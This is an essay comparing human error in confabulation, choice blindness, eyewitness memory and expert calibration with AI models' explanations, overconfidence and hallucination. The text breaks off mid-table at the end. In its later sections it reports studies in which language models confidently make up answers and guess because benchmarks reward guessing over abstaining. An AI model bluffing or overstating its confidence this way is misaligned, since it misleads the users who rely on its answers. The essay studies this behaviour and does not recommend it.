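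In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The researchers found a similar effect with 378 people and four different nightgowns. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked, often with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers had discovered the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

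They also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, some of which hinted at a later answer. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight hints, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs unprompted, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

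Some of those students may have been right. If 10 percent would have given the expected answer without a hint, about half of the 20 percent who gave it after a hint would probably have done so anyway. The experiment shows that the group's explanations left out a real cause, but it cannot show which students were wrong. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some words, the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the hint had probably influenced.

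People also report influences that did not exist. In another experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who had read a version without it predicted much the same effect, so readers' reports about their own reactions were no more informative than other people's guesses.

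Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might have been right that some other cause mattered more. Early critics added that the theory never defined the "process" people supposedly could not observe. When they reanalyzed a related experiment, they found that participants did have some access to that process.

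*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can observe themselves making it. A shopper could accurately report comparing the pairs and finding the last one softest without knowing that its position had made it seem softer. The objection matters for AI because an "explanation" can likewise describe the steps a system took or identify what changed the result, and the system could be accurate about one and wrong about the other.

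### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to examine individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent). Including every later sign of detection raised the total to no more than 26 percent. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work.

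Some people praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature could not have been their original reason. Others described the face they had chosen, and many said things too general to apply to one face more than the other. The 87 percent of swaps that went unnoticed at the time is therefore not a confabulation rate. But independent raters found explanations for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and certain as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart by how confident the speaker sounded.

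Detection varies widely between experiments:

| Experiment | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed at once or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% | 26% at most |
| *Manipulation Detection*, faces on a screen | 17% | – |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, neutral faces | – | 34% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions*, sad faces | – | 18% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |
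| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 92% |

The second row comes from a Singapore study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. By the end of the follow-up questions, 75 percent of its 32 participants had reported a swap. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* tested the same 60 people on both types of face. The last two rows come from *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, the most serious challenge to the original interpretation. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet.

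Grassi and colleagues ran two computer versions with a total of 64 people and eight swaps per person, then asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. In the version with colour photographs, people picked out 83 percent of the swaps they had not mentioned. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people who never spoke up, most thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. Someone who knowingly defends a choice they did not make is playing along rather than confabulating.

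The evidence is weaker for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. In the memory test, participants picked out only 29 percent of the face swaps they had not mentioned. But the test was imperfect, because they also picked out only 53 percent of the swaps they *had* mentioned, and wrongly picked about 9 percent of the unswapped pairs. If people who noticed a swap but said nothing remembered it as well as those who spoke up, participants had noticed roughly half of the unmentioned swaps (0.47 × 53% + 0.53 × 9% ≈ 29%). Their pupils also widened more after swaps, whether or not they mentioned them, which suggests surprise but cannot prove that they knew what had happened.

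A person performing a card trick may fool more people than a computer does, and may also make them more reluctant to complain. Detection also depends on what people are choosing. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85 percent of swaps between familiar chocolate brands. Choice blindness is real for some choices, but its rate for strangers' faces is weak evidence of how well people know why they took a job or approved a loan.

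### A baseline for machine explanations

Because these experiments involve healthy people, they can provide a human baseline for AI explanations. The same method is easy to apply to AI. A tester changes one feature of a case, such as the order of the options, measures whether the decision changes, and checks whether the explanation mentions that feature. Researchers use similar tests on language models' accounts of their own reasoning. A fair baseline should use ordinary decisions, because Nisbett and Wilson chose ones that people were likely to explain wrongly.

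The *Rabbit, Run* experiment suggests a second comparison, between a model's explanation and an outsider's guess. If someone who has seen only the case and the decision can identify what influenced the model as accurately as its explanation does, the explanation adds nothing, however sensible it sounds. Nisbett and Wilson's participants would often have failed this test, so a model could match them and still give its users no information about why it made its decision.

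Explanations no more reliable than a person's may be acceptable for a film recommendation. But an applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know what would have changed the decision, and a plausible but invented reason could lead them to fix the wrong thing. Matching human reliability is too low a standard for loan decisions, and a bank doesn't have to settle for it. The bank can run the same software twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the results. It can't do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first application when judging the second.

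## Records of real witnesses

Researchers can rarely count the errors in testimony outside the laboratory, because there is seldom a record of what the witness saw or heard. John Dean's testimony to the US Senate is a famous exception. As counsel to President Richard Nixon, Dean had helped hide the White House's part in the Watergate burglary, a 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. In June 1973 he gave senators a 245-page statement describing dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon after, the senators learned that Nixon had secretly taped his conversations in the Oval Office.

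### John Dean and the White House tapes

In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two meetings. The first took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. Dean said that Nixon had begun by asking him to sit down, praising his work and saying he was pleased that the criminal charges had stopped at Gordon Liddy, a minor conspirator. Dean also said he had warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel.

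Almost none of this account matches the transcript. Nixon did compliment Dean later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean did not remember that phrase. Dean had also predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise", rather than warning Nixon. When a senator pressed him for exact words, Dean admitted that he had only inferred Nixon's pleasure, but then vouched for the wording of a compliment that Nixon had not given him. Neisser thinks this questioning may have made Dean more believable.

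Dean remembered the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, much better. He had spent the first hour delivering a report he had prepared, including a warning about a "cancer" close to the presidency, and his testimony about that hour was largely accurate. He barely mentioned the rest of the meeting. Nixon had said several times that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars, which Dean remembered but placed in a meeting eight days earlier.

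Neisser concluded that Dean was often wrong even about the gist of a conversation, but right about what had been going on in the White House. Nixon did know about the cover-up and was willing to pay for silence. Dean remembered what he had rehearsed or heard repeatedly, and he turned it into specific scenes that had not happened as he described them. Neisser studied one ambitious man and two meetings, and he only guessed at how far other people do the same.

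The case shows how much an error count depends on the ground truth. If a marker checked each statement, Dean's account of the opening of the September meeting would score close to zero, but he would be right about what the senators most cared about, whether Nixon knew. Many AI tests check each statement, so if a model summarised a meeting correctly but invented the quotations, they would count each quotation as a hallucination. Anyone who excuses Dean because he was right overall should either judge the model the same way or explain why its task requires exact words.

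### Memories of September 11

Many people feel certain that they remember where they were when they heard shocking news. Psychologists call such memories flashbulb memories and test them by asking people about the event soon afterwards and again later. For *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (2015), Hirst, Phelps and colleagues surveyed people in several American cities in the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about one, three and ten years later. Each time, the 202 people who completed all four surveys answered six questions about how they had learned of the attacks, such as where they were and what they were doing.

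After one year, 63 percent of participants' answers matched what they had first reported, compared with about 56 percent after three years and about 60 percent after ten. Almost nobody said they had forgotten. Average confidence stayed above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, and at ten years people with more consistent memories were no more confident than the others. One participant first reported making breakfast in the kitchen. A year later she remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in the last two surveys she remembered ironing there.

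These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a person's first report might have been wrong. One of the six questions asked about feelings, which people recall especially inconsistently, and without it consistency at ten years was 65 percent. The people who stayed in the study for a decade were not a representative sample of Americans. Still, when two accounts of the same moment conflict, at least one is usually wrong, and the participants' confidence gave little indication of the error.

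People remembered facts about the attacks better. Average accuracy fell from 91 percent in the first survey to 80 percent after a year and then stayed there. People corrected many of their errors when the media repeated the facts. For example, the share who knew where President George W. Bush had been fell from 90 to 60 percent in the first year, then rose to 85 percent after a popular documentary, *Fahrenheit 9/11*, showed him in a classroom. Media coverage could not correct errors about people's own experiences, such as a false memory of folding laundry, and people tended to repeat those errors from one survey to the next.

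Dramatic memories may be unusual mainly in how sure people are of them. In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 students on 12 September 2001 about the attacks and about a recent everyday event. Over the following weeks and months, both memories became less consistent at about the same rate, but the students became less confident only in the everyday one. As with the word lists, the human baseline would therefore depend on what kind of memory a tester chose.

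### What DNA exonerations can and cannot show

*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States by 2016, and that mistaken eyewitness identification had contributed to more than 70 percent of them. In the first 250 cases, the share was 76 percent (190 cases).

These figures give the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a mistaken witness, not the share of witnesses who are mistaken, though people sometimes quote them as if they meant that most eyewitnesses are wrong. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, point out that DNA testing is particularly useful when a stranger has committed a sexual assault, and in such cases the victim has often identified someone. A mistaken identification in a robbery that left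 no DNA would not enter the data. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which also covers cases without DNA evidence, 703 of more than 2,400 exonerations, or about 29 percent, involved mistaken witnesses.

Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of cases, and nobody records how many arrests or trials rely on an eyewitness. If 10,000 convictions had depended on eyewitnesses, 190 known mistakes would be 1.9 percent of them, compared with 0.019 percent of a million. Neither figure would include the innocent people whom no test has cleared. Likewise, a collection of court filings with invented citations can't show how often a model invents one.

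### Counting errors in police lineups

Police lineups provide a better count. In a modern lineup, the witness looks at one suspect and usually five or more fillers, people who fit the offender's description but whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler is therefore certainly wrong, even if nobody finds out whether the suspect was guilty.

The Houston police ran 348 photo lineups this way in 2013 for robberies by strangers. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, give the results, combined here for the two ways of showing the photographs:

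| Witness's confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Fillers as a share of picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 19% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 54% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 78% |
| All | 114 | 104 | 48% |

The other 130 witnesses picked nobody. So at least 30 percent of all witnesses, and at least 48 percent of those who picked someone, made a mistake. The true rates are higher if any of the chosen suspects were innocent, or if any witness failed to recognise an offender who was there.

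The filler picks also give a rough upper limit on the most dangerous error, picking an innocent suspect. If a lineup is fair, an innocent suspect should attract about as many picks as any one filler. With five fillers to each suspect, 104 filler picks imply that at most about 21 of the 114 suspect picks were of innocent suspects. The real number is probably lower, because some witnesses pick a filler when the offender is also in the lineup.

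Ordinary police files can leave out these errors. Wixted and Wells cite studies in which officers always recorded picks of the suspect but failed to record picks of fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. AI developers and their customers can use a similar method, but they should record every result. A company could mix cases with known answers into a system's daily work and count the errors it makes on them in real use, without having to check every other case.

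### The dispute over confidence

In the Houston table, confident witnesses picked far fewer fillers than hesitant ones. Yet courts had increasingly believed that a witness's confidence reveals little about accuracy. In a 2014 court brief, the American Psychological Association cited research in which the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.29, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

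Ronald Cotton's case shows why a witness's confidence in court should be treated with suspicion. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her. At the trial in 1985 she was certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw his photograph. In experiments, too, telling witnesses that they picked the right person makes them more confident and changes their memory of how confident they were before they were told. The effect is stronger when they picked the wrong person.

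Wixted and Wells argue that courts should distrust this later confidence but pay close attention to what a witness says at the first test. Their argument applies to adults and depends on how the police run that test. The lineup should contain only one suspect, who should not stand out from the fillers. The police should warn the witness that the offender may be absent, and the person running the lineup should not know who the suspect is. The witness should then state their confidence immediately, before hearing anything about the choice.

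Across 15 laboratory experiments with fair lineups and prompt confidence ratings, suspects picked with 90 to 100 percent confidence were guilty 97 percent of the time on average, compared with 64 percent for those picked with 0 to 20 percent confidence. The older correlations came from similar experiments. But a correlation summarizes all the results in one number, which can be modest even when the most confident witnesses are much more accurate than the least confident.

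The 97 percent figure also leaves out picks of fillers, since the police would not charge a filler. Suppose 100 confident witnesses each pick someone from a lineup. Of these, 85 correctly pick the offender, and the other 15 pick someone from a lineup that doesn't include the offender. If each of those 15 lineups has six equally plausible faces, only about 2.5 of the mistakes will fall on an innocent suspect. The witnesses are right 85 percent of the time, but their picks of *suspects* are right 97 percent of the time (85 ÷ 87.5). A court needs the second figure, but someone comparing human memory with a machine's needs the first, because the difference comes from the fillers and not from the witnesses' memories.

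Even the second figure, 97 percent, depends on how often the police put the offender in the lineup. Half the lineups in most of the experiments contained the offender, but Wixted and Mickes estimate that only 35 percent did in Houston. If witnesses behaved in the same way, the figure would fall to about 95 percent in Houston, and to about 79 percent for a police force that had the offender in only a tenth of its lineups.

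The Houston estimate comes from a statistical model, because nobody knows which suspects were guilty. Critics objected that the innocent suspects may have stood out, or that witnesses may already have seen them on social media. Wixted and Mickes answered that people who had only read the witness's description picked the suspect no more often than chance, and that allowing for bias did not improve the model's fit. They also tested the model on laboratory data, where it estimated the known share of guilty suspects fairly well. This makes serious bias less likely, but the description test covered only 30 lineups and couldn't show whether a witness had already seen the suspect online.

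Unfair lineups make confident identifications less reliable. In one experiment, the offender had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, highly confident identifications of the suspect were right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the lineup was fair. The 86 percent figure was itself lower than in most other studies, and Wixted and Wells could not explain why. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, other researchers think confidence is still useful when lineups fall short of the ideal. The experiment only partly fits that view, because jurors who trusted a highly confident witness from an unfair lineup would have been wrong about a third of the time.

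A poor view of the offender may be less damaging, because witnesses seem to allow for it. In a study with 6,230 participants, 33 percent of those who saw the offender from 10 feet away picked a suspect with high confidence, compared with fewer than 3 percent at 210 feet. The highly confident picks at 210 feet were still right 89 percent of the time. In another experiment, however, only 63 percent of the highly confident picks at 20 metres were right, though this figure is uncertain because there were only 19 such picks. Wixted and Mickes stress how rare these picks were. Their rarity limits the number of mistakes across the whole system, but it does little to help a defendant whom one of those witnesses has picked.

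Berkowitz, Elizabeth Loftus and their colleagues accept that low confidence at the first test is a warning sign. They object to treating high confidence as near-proof, as they believe Wixted did when he told a New York jury in 2019 that initial confidence was the most important factor. They cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when completely certain. They also note that a witness's first police test may not really be their first test, because they may already have seen the suspect's photograph in a newspaper or on Facebook.

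The two sides also disagree about the DNA exonerations. Wixted and Wells wrote that most of the mistaken witnesses in these cases had been unsure at the start, citing a book by the law professor Brandon Garrett. Garrett, writing with Berkowitz and others, rejects that reading of his data. In the 161 cases with trial records, 34 witnesses (21 percent) testified that they had been uncertain at first. Others had initially picked someone else or nobody. But the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases, so nobody knows how confident most of the witnesses were at first. Garrett and his co-authors have the stronger argument, because the exonerations show that a witness who is confident in court can be badly wrong but can't show that a confident first identification is reliable.

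### Safeguards instead of an accepted error rate

Courts and police forces have responded mainly by changing how they collect and use identifications. In 1998 a panel of psychologists recommended the lineup rules that Wixted and Wells later adopted as their conditions. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (Mickes, Amendola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department, the National Research Council and the International Association of Chiefs of Police have since called for police to record a witness's confidence at the first identification. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (2025) also recommends filming the procedure, partly because quick identifications tend to be more accurate than slow ones.

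After *State v. Henderson*, New Jersey began instructing jurors in 2012 that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells think this is too sweeping, because it could lead jurors to ignore a witness's initial hesitation. Massachusetts came closer to the evidence in 2015 by warning jurors especially about certainty that a witness did not express at the first identification.

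Corroboration can help before a lineup as well as at trial. If detectives must have independent evidence against a suspect before showing the suspect's photograph to a witness, fewer lineups will contain an innocent suspect, and identifications will be more likely to be right. But in a study of 306 California lineups in which the witness picked someone, the police had no earlier evidence against the suspect in 40 percent of cases and only minimal evidence in another 30 percent.

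None of these measures sets a rate of mistaken identification that courts will accept, which supports the idea that institutions respond to human fallibility with safeguards rather than adopting it as a standard. But the response was slow and incomplete. The psychologist Hugo Münsterberg warned about eyewitness memory in 1908, decades before most of the reforms. More than 60 percent of American police agencies still use showups, in which the witness sees only the suspect, often in police custody. A showup has no fillers, so it cannot expose a witness who is guessing. Courts that admit such evidence tolerate some error in practice, though nobody has measured it or approved a figure.

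The courts' reliance on eyewitnesses is a weak reason to accept equally fallible software, because the harm from a mistake depends on who is wrongly identified. In Houston, witnesses mistakenly identified people whom the police already knew to be innocent at least 104 times. A face-matching program might make exactly as many mistakes as the witnesses while searching a database of people about whom the police knew nothing. It would meet the parity standard, but it could put more innocent people under suspicion.

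## How well experts and models know when they are wrong

The hesitant witnesses in Houston were usually wrong, but their hesitation gave the police a reason to doubt them. An unsure doctor can order another test, and an unsure lawyer can look up a case before citing it. A person and an AI system can therefore make the same number of errors and do very different amounts of harm, depending on how reliably each is less confident in its wrong answers.

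### Three ways to score confidence

Someone with perfect calibration is right 70 percent of the time when they say they are 70 percent sure, and likewise at every other level of confidence. People and models fall short of this, and researchers measure the shortfall in several ways. In this invented example, a person answers ten questions and says how likely each answer is to be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
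|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All (average 75%) | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The overconfidence score is the mean confidence minus the share correct, here 75 − 70 = 5 points. A negative score means underconfidence. The score here is small because two larger errors partly cancel out. The person was overconfident by 30 points on the first five answers and underconfident by 20 points on the rest.

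Expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Because it ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. When two groups each contain half the answers and have gaps of 30 and 20 points, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points.

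The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 90 percent confidence adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.65, for a Brier score of 0.265. That is worse than the 0.25 this person would have scored by saying "50 percent" every time, which conveys no information.

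Good calibration is not enough either, so researchers also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the person had said "70 percent" ten times, the first two scores would both be a perfect zero, but nobody could have told from those ratings which three answers were wrong.

### Why weather forecasters do well

In *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether a European or an Asian child had made each drawing in a set. The participants were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68 percent. When predicting from charts whether share prices would rise or fall, they were right 47 percent of the time and 65 percent confident. On easy questions the pattern reversed, and people who got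 more than about 80 percent right tended to be underconfident. Psychologists call this reversal the hard-easy effect.

Professional training does not ensure that people know when they are wrong. Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 doctors two easy and two difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 55 percent of the easy cases and 6 percent of the difficult ones correctly, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale of 0 to 10. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could have kept them from catching their mistakes.

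Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that about 15 percent of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

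Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time, and their other forecasts were similarly reliable. The most likely reason is feedback. Forecasters make the same kind of numerical prediction every day and find out within a day or so whether it rained. A doctor, by contrast, may never learn what happened to a patient who went elsewhere, and a pundit who predicts something as vague as "growing instability" can usually claim to have been right.

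These professions differ in other ways too, since weather forecasters, for example, have good computer models and long records of how often it rains. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested feedback directly in 1980 by showing people a detailed account of their calibration after each round of 200 questions. Most of the improvement came after the first round, and it carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. The feedback also has to be accurate, unlike the encouragement that made mistaken witnesses more certain.

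### The trouble with hard questions

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991) that psychologists had made people look overconfident by choosing misleading questions. Test writers like to ask whether Rome is further north than New York, for example, because so many people wrongly say it isn't. On the usual kind of general-knowledge questions, Gigerenzer's participants were right about 53 percent of the time but 67 percent confident. When asked which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, they were right about 72 percent of the time and 71 percent confident.

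Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. A tester will therefore find overconfidence when using hard questions and underconfidence when using easy ones, even among people who don't generally overrate themselves.

The criticism is strong against any single overconfidence score, such as the 15 points from the children's drawings, but it applies less to Meyer's doctors. Choosing difficult cases explains why the doctors were usually wrong, but their confidence fell by less than one point on the scale, which gave them little warning of how much harder those cases were. We can learn almost nothing about whether people or an AI model are better calibrated by comparing people's overconfidence score on one test with the model's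 score on another.

### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* by giving people and models the same kind of questions. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that models could not just repeat an answer from their training data. Five models answered the full set, and people recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000. The table compares the people with the three most accurate models.

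| | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |

The people and the models were about equally unreliable when they claimed 100 percent confidence. The people were right 81 percent of the time, and the estimates for these three models ranged from 80 to 86 percent. The models rarely reported much doubt, whereas the people rated nearly 35 percent of their answers as a coin toss and got 54 percent of those right.

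The models' confidence did contain some information, but small differences in confidence corresponded to large differences in accuracy. According to the trend that Sun and colleagues fitted, GPT-4o was right about 80 percent of the time at 100 percent confidence but only about 54 percent of the time at 90 percent. A developer who knew this could correct the figures before showing them to users, who would otherwise trust answers given at 90 percent confidence even though nearly half of them are wrong.

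GPT-4o came within three points of the human baseline on accuracy, and o1 beat it. Under a parity standard based only on errors, o1 would pass and GPT-4o would nearly pass. But someone deciding which answers to double-check would have much less information to guide them with either model than with the people.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but people's confidence rose more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. Showing the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy. A human baseline taken from people who use AI could therefore include the AI's overconfidence as well as its errors.

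The models and the people were unsure about different questions. The correlation between their confidence was only 0.08. That is why seeing the model's answer helped. People who were least confident at the start gained 8.6 points of accuracy, while those who were more confident gained almost nothing.

### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Later results are more mixed than those for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from the law school admission test and underconfident on easy science questions, the same hard-easy effect that people show.

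Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at which that person would die. The model then estimated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Changing the margin varied the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. The researchers calculated the true chance from official US life tables. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, while the true chance was about 10 percent. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 81 percent and the true chance was 92 percent.

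Those averages combine types of model with very different calibration. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5 percent confidence and a score of 54.2 percent on this task. Their expected calibration error was about 4 points, compared with 15 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, was 80 percent confident and 53 percent accurate. Reasoning seems to help, but the models may have seen the life tables in training, and good calibration on life expectancy may not carry over to law or medicine.

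Michael and colleagues also left out 54 responses in which a model answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned how to score them. These responses were too few to change the averages much, but in each one the model did what a well-calibrated person would do. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether reasoning models have caught up with people.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models varied less with difficulty than people's confidence does. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy, so some of that confidence came from imitating the role. Asking for the confidence first and the answer separately reduced the overconfidence.

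A model may also trust an answer more because it is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user. They gave some wrong answers almost no chance of being right when a user had proposed them, but up to a 60 percent chance when they had proposed the answers themselves. Confidence in these tests was also largely unrelated to accuracy, whereas Michael and colleagues found a strong relationship. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's confidence is informative and should test whether it is on the intended task.

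The worst result comes from a small on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that its average confidence on factual questions was 98.8 percent and its expected calibration error was 70 points. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. It confidently made up answers to 69 percent of 110 questions with a false premise, such as requests for details about something that does not exist.

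Pandey and colleagues tested a remedy that any app developer could use: they asked the model the same question several times and had the app abstain when the answers disagreed. In their test, confident confabulation fell from 75 to 3 percent, and accuracy on the questions the app still answered rose from 43 to 83 percent. The method takes more computation and leaves more questions unanswered, but it shows that repeated answers can provide usable evidence of a model's uncertainty even when its stated confidence is worthless.

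### Why a model guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns early training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and the second part of the explanation covers why it doesn't.

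Most tests that developers use to tune and compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Students face the same incentive in many exams, but they also learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences.

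Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is above zero. Multiplying that score by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50 percent means a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent means 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90 percent means 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third.

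The same formula can turn a judgement about harm into the minimum confidence needed to give an answer. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a system should suggest a dose only when it is more than 90 percent sure. This threshold does not depend on human error rates, so if pharmacists guess at 70 percent confidence, that is a reason to improve their procedures, not to lower the threshold.

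But the rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In Sun's experiment, GPT-4o was right about 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent confident. Under a 75 percent threshold, it would answer such questions and lose an average of about 0.8 points on each. Apple's small model was nearly 99 percent confident whatever the question, so it would hardly ever abstain.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the benchmarks cause. Developers can train a model to abstain even if that lowers its leaderboard score by a few points, and some evidently do.

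### What AA-Omniscience counts

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to measure both what models know and whether they abstain when they don't. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models must answer in their own words without tools such as web search. The subjects include business, health, law and software engineering.

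Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a hallucination rate of about 70 percent. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 100 questions, or about 70 percent of the 32 it did not get right. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46 (68 − 22), which confirms the figure.

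The same arithmetic gives approximate results for two of Google's models:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
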